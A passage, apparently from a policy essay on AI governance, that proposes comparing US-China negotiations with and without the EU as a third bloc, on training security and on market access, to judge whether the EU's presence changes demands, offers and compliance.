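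Evidence on what a third bloc changes would have to come from similar negotiations with and without one. Researchers could compare talks on security during training with talks on market access and record what the third bloc demanded, whether the others offered more or less after it joined, and whether all of them kept the agreement. If the EU raised as many obstacles on security as on market access, the distinction between its roles as buyer and developer would explain little. If the United States and China accepted stricter limits with the EU present than they had without it, and then kept to them, the case for including a third bloc would be much stronger.
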